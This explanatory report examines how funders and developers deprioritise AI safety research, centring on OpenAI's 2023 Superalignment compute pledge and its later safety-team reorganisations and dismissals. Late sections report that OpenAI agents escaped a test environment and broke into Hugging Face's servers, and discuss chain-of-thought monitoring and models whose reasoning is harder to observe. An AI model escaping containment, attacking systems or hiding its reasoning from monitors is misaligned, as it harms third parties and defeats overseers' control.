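# How AI safety research is deprioritised by funders and developers

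## What it means to deprioritise safety research

AI safety research is deprioritised when its money, computing power, staff, access to models or freedom to publish falls relative to a stated baseline, although no rule forbids the research. Executives, grantmakers or officials usually make the decision, and they may never announce it. The documented cases come from three of the companies that build the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic), a large philanthropic funder, and the governments of the United States and Britain.

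A formal prohibition is a written rule, with legal or contractual force, that forbids a kind of research or its funding. An organisation shelves research when it stops a project or leaves the results unpublished without forbidding the work.

### Safety research and who pays for it

Safety research is meant to find, understand or reduce harm from AI systems, whereas capability research is meant to make the systems able to do more. Some safety researchers work on interpretability, which means trying to work out what the numbers inside a trained model do. Others test for dangerous abilities by setting a model a task, such as breaking into a computer network, and recording how far it gets. Others study harm to users, for instance whether a chatbot misleads patients or makes lonely people dependent on it.

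Definitions of safety research differ on whether they include work on harm to users. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts safety and reliability research both before and after a product's release, while an earlier survey by Delaney and colleagues counted only technical work before release. An organisation's safety share is the part of its research budget, staff or compute (the processor time used to train, run and study AI models) that goes to safety research. Under the narrower definition, a company could close its whole programme on harm to users without changing its safety share. Harm to users is also the area that critics most often call neglected. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that research on addiction and the loss of skills is neglected, and Strauss and colleagues found no paper on addiction or on relationships with chatbots in their sample.

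Safety research is also hard to distinguish from capability research, and legitimate safety research can advance capability, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a laboratory might divide its chips. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do harm and also easier to sell. Strauss and colleagues credit such work with helping to bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence. A laboratory that classifies this work as safety research will report a larger safety share than one that classifies it as product development, even if both do the same work.

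Developers fund their own internal safety research, and outsiders can learn little about it from their accounts. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders cannot work out the share spent on safety from these figures.

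Philanthropic foundations fund safety work outside the companies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software host Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). This money is not fully independent of the developers. Stan links the next wave of it to the stock-market listings of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, lists laboratory employees and the OpenAI Foundation among the sources, and suspects that the big individual donors also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in AI valuations would shrink safety grants even if no donor changed their mind about safety.

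Governments also fund AI safety work. The US centre that tests AI models, a division of the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### Five ways to lose ground

The most familiar way to deprioritise safety research is to withdraw its funding. A company can cut a team's budget, and a foundation can decline to renew a grant. Because grants expire, a funder can often leave a field without taking any action.

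Compute is scarcer than money in some laboratories. Gan writes the constraint as x + s + i = 1, where x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, s the share for safety research, and i the share that serves customers. An increase in any one share has to come out of the others. A popular product can therefore take compute from safety research even if nobody who approved the launch had safety in mind. Safety researchers on full salaries cannot run experiments on large models without chips.

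An organisation can also reduce its safety research staff by dissolving a team. It can do so without an announcement by leaving vacancies unfilled, or by lending team members to a product launch and not bringing them back.

Access to models and to data about their use matters most to researchers outside the companies. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the developers hold logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model after its main training, and the results of internal tests. Even a well-funded university team cannot measure how months of chatbot use affect people without seeing users' conversations.

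Unlike cutting a team's resources, withholding permission to publish can leave the research itself intact. A company may impose an embargo, a fixed delay between finishing a paper and being allowed to publish it. It may also be closed by default, which means that research stays private unless someone decides to release it. Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships with companies typically require corporate approval before publication. In each case, the published papers, reports and posts are no longer a good guide to what the researchers did. Outsiders also find it harder to notice when a team loses money, compute or staff, because a team that has stopped publishing may still be working or may no longer exist.

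### Compared with what?

A claim that safety research has been deprioritised needs to specify a baseline, such as last year's amount, last year's share, or a promise. Suppose an imaginary laboratory has promised safety research 20 percent of its compute every year. In one year, its total compute grows from 100 to 500 units, while the compute for safety research grows from 10 to 20. Safety research then has twice as much compute as the year before, but its share has fallen from 10 to 4 percent, and it has 80 units less than the laboratory promised.

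| Baseline | What it implies for this year | What safety research got |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's amount | 10 units | 20 units: the amount has doubled |
| Last year's share (10 percent) | 50 units | 20 units: the share has fallen to 4 percent |
| The promise (20 percent) | 100 units | 20 units: the promise has been missed by 80 |

A laboratory's press office can announce that its safety research has doubled in the same week that a former employee complains that the research has collapsed, and both can be using accurate figures.

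The right baseline depends on what safety research needs. The amount matters if each experiment takes a fixed quantity of compute, because a team with 20 units can then run twice as many experiments as a team with 10. The share matters if the models being studied grow as well. If the laboratory spends its 500 units on much larger models, studying them probably takes more compute, and 20 units may produce less understanding than 10 did the year before. In Gan's model, safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount, but this is an assumption, not a measurement. Total compute in his scenario doubles every six months, so the compute in a fixed 5 percent share doubles too. With growth that fast, a laboratory can let the share fall for a long time and still report more safety compute than ever.

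A research area's share of papers is an imperfect measure of deprioritisation because it can fall when other areas grow. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that interpretability fell from 56 to 33 percent of safety papers between 2020 and 2025, as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), alignment training and safeguards expanded. That fall could have happened without any cut to interpretability research.

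The problem with promises is usually their wording. If the imaginary laboratory had promised 20 percent of the compute it held on the day of the promise, 20 units would have been enough to keep its word. OpenAI made roughly this kind of promise in 2023, when it committed 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to that point, to be used over four years.

An outside recommendation is not a baseline in this sense. Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan cites, called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A laboratory that spends 4 percent is far below that and arguably should spend more, but it has not deprioritised safety research if it has never given or promised a larger share.

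### Failed, moved or starved

Suppose an interpretability team of ten people publishes nothing for a year and then vanishes from its company's website. Three explanations would look the same from outside. The researchers may have tested their method, found that it did worse than something simpler, and stopped. The company may have moved the work to another team made up of much the same people. Or the company may have withheld resources, praising the team in public while ignoring its requests for compute and not replacing the people who left.

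If research on a safety method was cut because the method failed, there should be technical evidence of the failure. The researchers should be able to show what test they ran, what they compared the method with and how much worse it performed, and the result should predate the cut. The explanation is more credible if the people who did the work agree that the method failed, and if their time and compute went to another safety method rather than a product.

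If safety research has been moved rather than dropped, a named team should be responsible for it, with a similar number of researchers, a similar allocation of compute and, within perhaps a year, new results. An organisation chart is weak evidence by itself, since a team can be assigned the research along with several other duties and neglect it.

Starvation is the hardest form of deprioritisation to establish because the organisation officially supports the research. Establishing it requires comparing what the organisation promised or budgeted with what the researchers received, and the evidence is mostly internal, such as usage logs, emails, refused requests and unfilled vacancies. Outsiders tend to get this evidence from former employees, who may have a grievance or may have seen only their own part of the organisation. The organisation has a reputation to protect, so neither side's account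 should settle the matter alone. Several accounts that agree on amounts and dates are much stronger evidence, and documents are stronger still.

It can also be hard to tell whether research was denied resources or dropped because it failed. A team with a tenth of the compute it asked for may get poor results, and its managers may then close the project as a failure, even though the results only show that the method did badly at that scale. A sound decision to drop a weak method can also feel like being denied resources to the person who believed in it. It therefore matters a lot whether the resources were cut before or after the results disappointed.

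### Undone science

Well before the present AI companies existed, sociologists used the term "undone science" for research that nobody forbids but nobody does. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2009), in *Undone Science*, define it as areas of research "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" that social movements or civil society organisations often think deserve more work. The idea builds on earlier writing by one of the co-authors, David Hess. His later book, also called *Undone Science*, applies it to movements that try to change whole industries.

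The concept explains how research can be systematically neglected without anyone ordering it. Elites set the agenda for both public and private funders, and modern research is expensive. Over many separate decisions, the knowledge produced therefore tends to fit the assumptions and interests of the people with the money. Frickel and colleagues stress that this is "only a tendency", because funders differ, elites disagree with each other, scientists keep some autonomy, and some projects need no outside grant.

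Research can be neglected even when nobody bans it, as happened with chlorine-free chemistry. Chemical companies spent about a century developing chlorinated products, and environmental campaigners argued that a range of chlorine-free chemicals and processes might have existed by now if research had not favoured chlorine so heavily. Cost can have the same effect. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* lists lack of profit and excessive expense among the reasons research goes undone, and gives the example of rare diseases, which mainstream medicine long neglected until patients' associations won attention for them. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) predicts that, in science done on large shared AI platforms, questions outside the platform's agenda will become harder to ask "not by prohibition" but because work on them will be slower, less visible and harder to fund.

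The most direct evidence of unwritten limits on research comes from interviews that Joanna Kempner and her colleagues held with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities. Formal rules accounted for only some of what these researchers felt unable to study. More often they described unwritten limits, which they had learned when their own or a colleague's work drew a rebuke. Some alcoholism researchers, for example, wanted to run trials that teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, but held back because of groups that insist on lifelong abstinence. Kempner's team chose the fields to show the range of such experiences, not how common they are, and the pressure in her examples came mostly from activists. The interviews therefore make it plausible that unwritten limits deter research, but they are weak evidence that this happens inside AI laboratories.

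Undone science also covers cases that a baseline misses. Deprioritisation implies a fall from an earlier level, but research on emotional dependence on chatbots may never have had much of a budget anywhere. Strauss and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to commercial incentives, since the companies with the fullest data on live systems have the least reason to study the resulting harm in public, and partly to a school of thought that worries mainly about unlikely catastrophes. This is plausible, but their evidence is a gap in published papers, which cannot show whether any manager ever rejected a proposal.

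Frickel and colleagues use the sociologist Gross's term "negative knowledge" for knowledge that people consider dangerous or not worth pursuing, and they observe that what one group calls undone science may be negative knowledge to another. A funder who refuses a proposal on those grounds could be right, since the method may be hopeless or the results may help attackers more than defenders. The only way to find out is to look at the funder's reasons.

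## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and promised 20 percent of its compute to the problem the team was working on. The promise seemed to give outsiders a definite baseline for OpenAI's safety research. By late May 2024 OpenAI had disbanded the team, and people familiar with the work were telling a reporter that OpenAI had never provided the compute. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its promise. Who is right depends largely on how one reads the announcement.

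### The announcement

The team worked on aligning superintelligence, which means making AI much smarter than people follow human intent. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, argued that existing methods would stop working because they depend on human supervision, and people would not be able to supervise a system much smarter than they are. Sutskever and Leike, who led the team together, gave themselves four years to solve the problem.

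Their plan needed a lot of compute. They wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. To build it, they would have to train it on tasks too hard for people to grade, so other AI systems would help with the grading. They would also have to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. They meant to deliberately train some misaligned models as well, to see whether their checks caught them.

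OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It did not say how many chips or hours of processor time that was, when in the four years the researchers would get it, or which executive would make sure they did. Leike seemed pleased with the amount, writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

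News outlets described the promise differently. The Decoder reported a pledge of 20 percent of "today's secured computing power", which is close to OpenAI's wording. The South China Morning Post ran a headline about a mission that would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute, which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of the compute the company had in any given year.

### Ten months of requests

Most of what the public knows about the team's compute comes from *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article in Fortune magazine (Kahn, 2024). Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work and named none of them because they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never done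 so and was changing the paperwork.

OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with a new project could ask for extra processors, which the company called "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team's budget never came close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that the leadership routinely turned down the team's requests for flex compute. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

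The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound, because flex compute was extra by definition and Kahn does not report how often other teams were refused. The low quarterly budget is stronger evidence, because one would expect it to reflect a promise of this size.

In December 2023 the team released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

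By then the team had also effectively lost Sutskever, one of its leaders. In November 2023 he and other members of OpenAI's board voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. He remained an employee until the following May but never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the trouble getting compute grew worse after this, and that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its compute. One source disagreed about the timing, saying the problems had been there from the start.

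If the five are right, the team's compute depended heavily on the chief scientist's influence, and the public promise counted for little once he had lost it. If the sixth is right, he had been unable to secure the promised compute even while he was in good standing.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. In the part of his statement that Fortune (2024) quoted, he made no complaint and called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". Leike resigned the same week. In posts on X that Fortune (2024) reported on 17 May, he wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn also quotes Leike as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute", Leike wrote, and it was getting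 harder to do the research.

Leike is the only named witness to the shortage. The passages in Kahn's article contain no figure, and "sometimes" is milder than "never". But he had run the team, he spoke within days of leaving, and his account agrees with what the unnamed sources said about refused requests.

OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and would reassign them within the company.

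### Twenty percent of what, and when?

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. The team did not know whether it would get 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. This claim comes from a single unnamed person, but the published wording, which gives no schedule, supports it.

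The promise could mean 20 percent each year or 5 percent each year because the word "compute" is ambiguous. If it means chips, OpenAI could set aside a fifth of the chips it had in July 2023 for four years, and the researchers would have 20 percent of that original stock every year. If it means processor time, a fifth of one year's total, spread evenly over four years, comes to 5 percent a year. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered or contracted to rent but could not yet use.

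All of these amounts refer to OpenAI's compute in July 2023, but the company kept growing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled its total every year after that. The last three columns of the table show the researchers' share of that total in each year.

| Year beginning | Fleet | 20 percent each year | 5 percent each year | 2 percent for three years, then 14 |
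|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 units | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| July 2024 | 300 units | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 units | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 units | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Even on the most generous of these schedules, the researchers end up with less than 1 percent of OpenAI's compute. If the pledge meant a fifth of all compute each year, they would have 540 units in the fourth year, but the schedules in the table give them 20, 5 or 14. If compute grew faster, doubling every six months as in Gan's scenario, 20 percent would shrink to about 0.3 percent by the fourth year.

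Growth also makes it easier to deliver the compute late. At 5 percent a year, the whole pledge amounts to 20 units running for one year. In the fourth year, the full fleet of 2,700 units could do that much processing in less than three days. On this reading, OpenAI could give the researchers nothing for three years and still fulfil the pledge in the final week.

There is a decent argument for leaving most of the compute until late, because the team expected to need vast amounts once it had built an automated researcher, and in 2023 it had not built one. But it also needed compute to build the automated researcher, and processors that arrive in 2027 can't be used for experiments planned for early 2024.

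### OpenAI's account

OpenAI described the end of the team as a restructuring. Quartz reported that the company had told Wired its other research efforts would absorb the work. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a post on X and wrote that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted tight feedback and rigorous testing. Kahn understood this as a shift from theoretical work on making much more powerful models safe to testing the models OpenAI was then developing.

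Some outsiders saw merit in the new arrangement. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, described it as moving the researchers into the broader research arm instead of keeping them isolated, though he also thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find problems before release and are harder to ignore than a separate team. But integration also makes their compute much harder to count separately.

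Superalignment was only part of OpenAI's safety work. The company also had safety staff on other teams and a preparedness team, launched in October 2023 to study catastrophic risks (Daily Maverick, 2024). OpenAI kept these groups after the events of May 2024, although it has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff since.

On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if so, what steps it would take (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, which unfortunately meant that OpenAI could answer yes without giving a number.

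Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The report contains no figure for what OpenAI had spent so far. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety work across the company, not for a specific team. Altman posted much the same the next day, in a message reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, but he wrote "at least 20% of the computing resources" and left out the words "secured to date". Taken literally, this was a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources for almost any purpose connected with safety.

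The 2023 announcement supports part of this account. Near the top, OpenAI mentions the new team and in the same sentence dedicates the compute "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. Further down, it dedicates the compute to solving superintelligence alignment and adds that it expects "many teams to contribute". It is therefore fair to read the commitment as compute that several teams could use.

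OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the new team's work on superintelligence alignment came in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and other risks. A year later, it counted the two together. This broader definition lets OpenAI include much more. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The company was moving resources towards safety at the time because an unreleased model had escaped its test environment (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). That figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, but if monitoring counts as a safety effort, a company could get most of the way to a fifth of its compute without doing any research on superintelligence.

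### Did OpenAI never deliver?

A more specific figure appeared in April 2026, two years after the team ended, when the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The two had memos compiled by Sutskever and other OpenAI staff, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Tech Brew's summary of the investigation puts the Superalignment team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not explain what this is a share of, or whether the number comes from a document or an interview.

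What the 1 to 2 percent figure means depends on the total it was measured against. If the team had 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's July 2023 compute, it was well below an even spread of 5 percent a year, though in line with the back-loaded schedule that Kahn's source had mentioned as a possibility. If it had 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the time, and the fleet was tripling yearly, then by May 2024 it had the equivalent of 2.5 to 5 percent of the July 2023 amount, which at most matches an even spread. The remark about old hardware suggests the team had less computing power than its share of chips would imply. Newer chips generally do more work, so a team with 2 percent of the chips, all of them old, has less than 2 percent of the processing power.

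Kahn's sources all agreed that the team got far less than 20 percent, whichever denominator is used. They may have known one another and shared a grievance, and no usage logs have become public to confirm their account. But the New Yorker's figure fits it, and OpenAI's reply to the senators does not contradict it, since Kwon's point was that the compute had never been for one team. The Superalignment team therefore probably did not get 20 percent of the July 2023 compute at any time in its ten months.

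This does not show that OpenAI broke its pledge. The four years run until July 2027, other teams may have used compute on the same problem, and OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would settle the question. The phrase "never delivered" in Kahn's headline fairly describes what the team received up to May 2024, but it was too early to judge the pledge itself, which had three years left to run.

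There is some reason to doubt that OpenAI will keep the promise in the remaining months, at least if the compute has to go to superintelligence alignment. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". One representative's remark is weak evidence about a large company, but a company spending a fifth of its 2023 compute on this problem would presumably have had researchers for the magazine to interview.

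### How a promise can lapse

OpenAI's executives divided compute quarter by quarter, and each quarter the team's requests competed with training runs and products that had their own deadlines. The pledge's only deadline was in July 2027, so managers could turn down one request after another from early 2024 without breaking it. The pledge could therefore go unmet without executives ever deciding to drop it. They may have decided to at some point, but no public evidence shows that they did.

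Nobody could say how far behind the company was because nobody had specified the amount of compute. Sutskever seems to have been informally responsible for the pledge, and when he stopped coming to work, no one with comparable influence took over asking for the compute. OpenAI published no accounts, so outsiders learned of the shortage only after the team had been disbanded, when people with direct knowledge of it talked to a journalist at some risk to their shares.

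A more detailed pledge would have been much harder to neglect. OpenAI could have promised the team a specific number of processor-hours each quarter, made one executive responsible for providing them, and published the total every year. The leadership could still have refused, but it would have had to break the promise openly in the first quarter it fell short, while Sutskever and Leike were still there to object.

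## How OpenAI's safety teams were dissolved or merged, 2024 to 2026

After ending its Superalignment team in May 2024, OpenAI kept reorganising its safety staff. By the summer of 2026 it had broken up two smaller teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and put its safety teams under a research executive. The Financial Times reported that it had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denies this. The company moved most of the people to other teams and never announced that it was giving up their work, so it is unclear how much of that work survived.

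### AGI Readiness

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Fortune (2024) reported that the AGI Readiness team worked on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for it. Miles Brundage, who led the team, had been at OpenAI for more than six years and advised its executives and board. His policy researchers had started OpenAI's programme in which outsiders test its models for flaws. They had also led the work on the first several system cards, the documents in which OpenAI describes a new model's risks and test results.

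Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave several reasons and declined to rank them. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, since it is hard to be impartial about an employer, and he felt he had already told the executives and the board much of what they needed to do.

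Brundage is a credible source on OpenAI's publishing limits because he worked under them and seems to have left without a grudge. He recommended OpenAI as a place to work for most people. But he described a general burden of review and did not accuse OpenAI of blocking a particular finding.

OpenAI moved the AGI Readiness team's former economics group under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and distributed everyone else among other teams. Brundage arranged to hand some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new team called Mission Alignment. Neither Brundage nor OpenAI appears to have published the size of AGI Readiness. In a Slack message to colleagues, one policy researcher who resigned after the breakup said they saw no place at OpenAI to continue the same kind of work.

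### The economists' findings

Wired reported in December 2025, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economics group. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, had concluded by September that it was difficult to publish high-quality research at OpenAI, according to Wired's account in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. In a parting message, he reportedly wrote of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. He declined to comment to Wired. Gizmodo reported that he had since joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

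OpenAI replied that its economists still publish rigorous analysis that is useful for policy, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. It also said it had hired a chief economist and widened the group's research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Hiring a chief economist does little to answer the complaint, because Chatterji already held that post in October 2024, almost a year before Cunningham left.

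Shortly after Cunningham's exit, Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued in a memo to staff that OpenAI should "build solutions" and not only publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. He could have written this to encourage economists to do more with their findings, or to justify leaving some unpublished.

Gizmodo and other outlets repeated Wired's reporting without independently confirming it, so the whole account comes from the same four people. Their statements are decent evidence that Cunningham wrote roughly what they described, but weaker evidence that OpenAI held back findings because they were unwelcome, since a company can also reject a paper for being poor. Outsiders could settle this only by seeing a rejected draft and the reviewers' objections to it, preferably beside a draft of similar quality with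 more positive conclusions that OpenAI did publish.

### Mission Alignment

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. It was meant to keep the company's models safe, trustworthy and in line with human values, according to *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026). In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and reassigned its six or seven employees. OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation" and did not say where the employees had gone.

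Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist, to study how AI would change the world and what might go wrong. He planned to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at the company, but it was unclear whether he would have a team. In July he announced that he was leaving OpenAI after almost nine years. He had been considering leaving for some time and thought he could work on AI safety from outside a leading laboratory, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026).

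Some of Brundage's projects had gone to this team, so within two years they had lost both the team that started them and the team that inherited them, along with both leaders. Moving six or seven people may well be routine in a company of OpenAI's size. Someone there may still be working on the projects, but the company has not made that easy to find out.

### Safety reports to research

The reorganisation of July 2026 affected far more of OpenAI's safety work. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which draws these details from a Wired report, notes that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under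 a research lead once before in the previous two years.

Heidecke had joined in 2021 and taken over safety systems in 2024. His work covered alignment, rule-based methods of training models to behave, and tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI kept his post as head of safety systems, but Glaese, one level up, now had charge of both research and safety. If a safety team and a research team disagreed about a delay or competed for the same chips, they could take the dispute to Glaese, who would also be answerable for the research.

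Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August, soon after Achiam and Heidecke. These three exits are weak evidence by themselves of how OpenAI valued safety, because the company was also losing senior people in other roles. Expansión reports that Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced their departures within two days of each other that month, after the heads of several product and science teams had left in April.

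### Preparedness

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, and their August report revealed the scale of the attack.

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of that July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping control and attacking other companies. It had also designed safeguards against such catastrophes. The newspaper reported in August that OpenAI had passed this work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risk and for cyberattacks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the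 change streamlining before its planned stock-market listing.

OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called head of safety. OpenAI gave other outlets the same statement. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

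Both accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams handle the separate risks, and neither claims that OpenAI has stopped assessing any of them. Constantin found no sign that anybody had lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to focus on self-improving AI systems, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

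They disagree about whether the new arrangement is still a team. In OpenAI's favour, the three specialists can compare notes, and their common manager, Jain, can see all their results. But Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, and the spokesperson named nobody whose whole job was Preparedness. Its former leader now works on one of the three risks. Constantin argues that no single team has a full view of the risks any more, which would matter most for dangers that span several subjects, such as an agent that breaks out of a test and then attacks another company.

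OpenAI could resolve this by saying whether Preparedness still has its own budget and staff, and who signs its overall assessment of a new model. If it has no separate staff and nobody signs the assessment, the Financial Times was right in substance, even if OpenAI still uses the name. If a named person signs it and has staff to support the judgement, "disbanded" was too strong.

### Three dismissals

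OpenAI had generally found new posts for staff when it broke up their teams. At the start of October 2026, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety could catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

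The dispute behind the dismissals was about monitoring AI models' reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the value of this monitoring before they joined OpenAI. By August 2026, they and other staff were worried about new designs that would reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni and several colleagues drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see.

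On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique of roughly this kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", and within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak. The fullest account of what followed is a later Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers and others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher then at Redwood Research who had worked on METR's investigation. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

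Each described a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Both later told the Journal that OpenAI's leaders had also cited the disappearing messages. Wang said she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

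On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its safety researchers talk freely with others in the field. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

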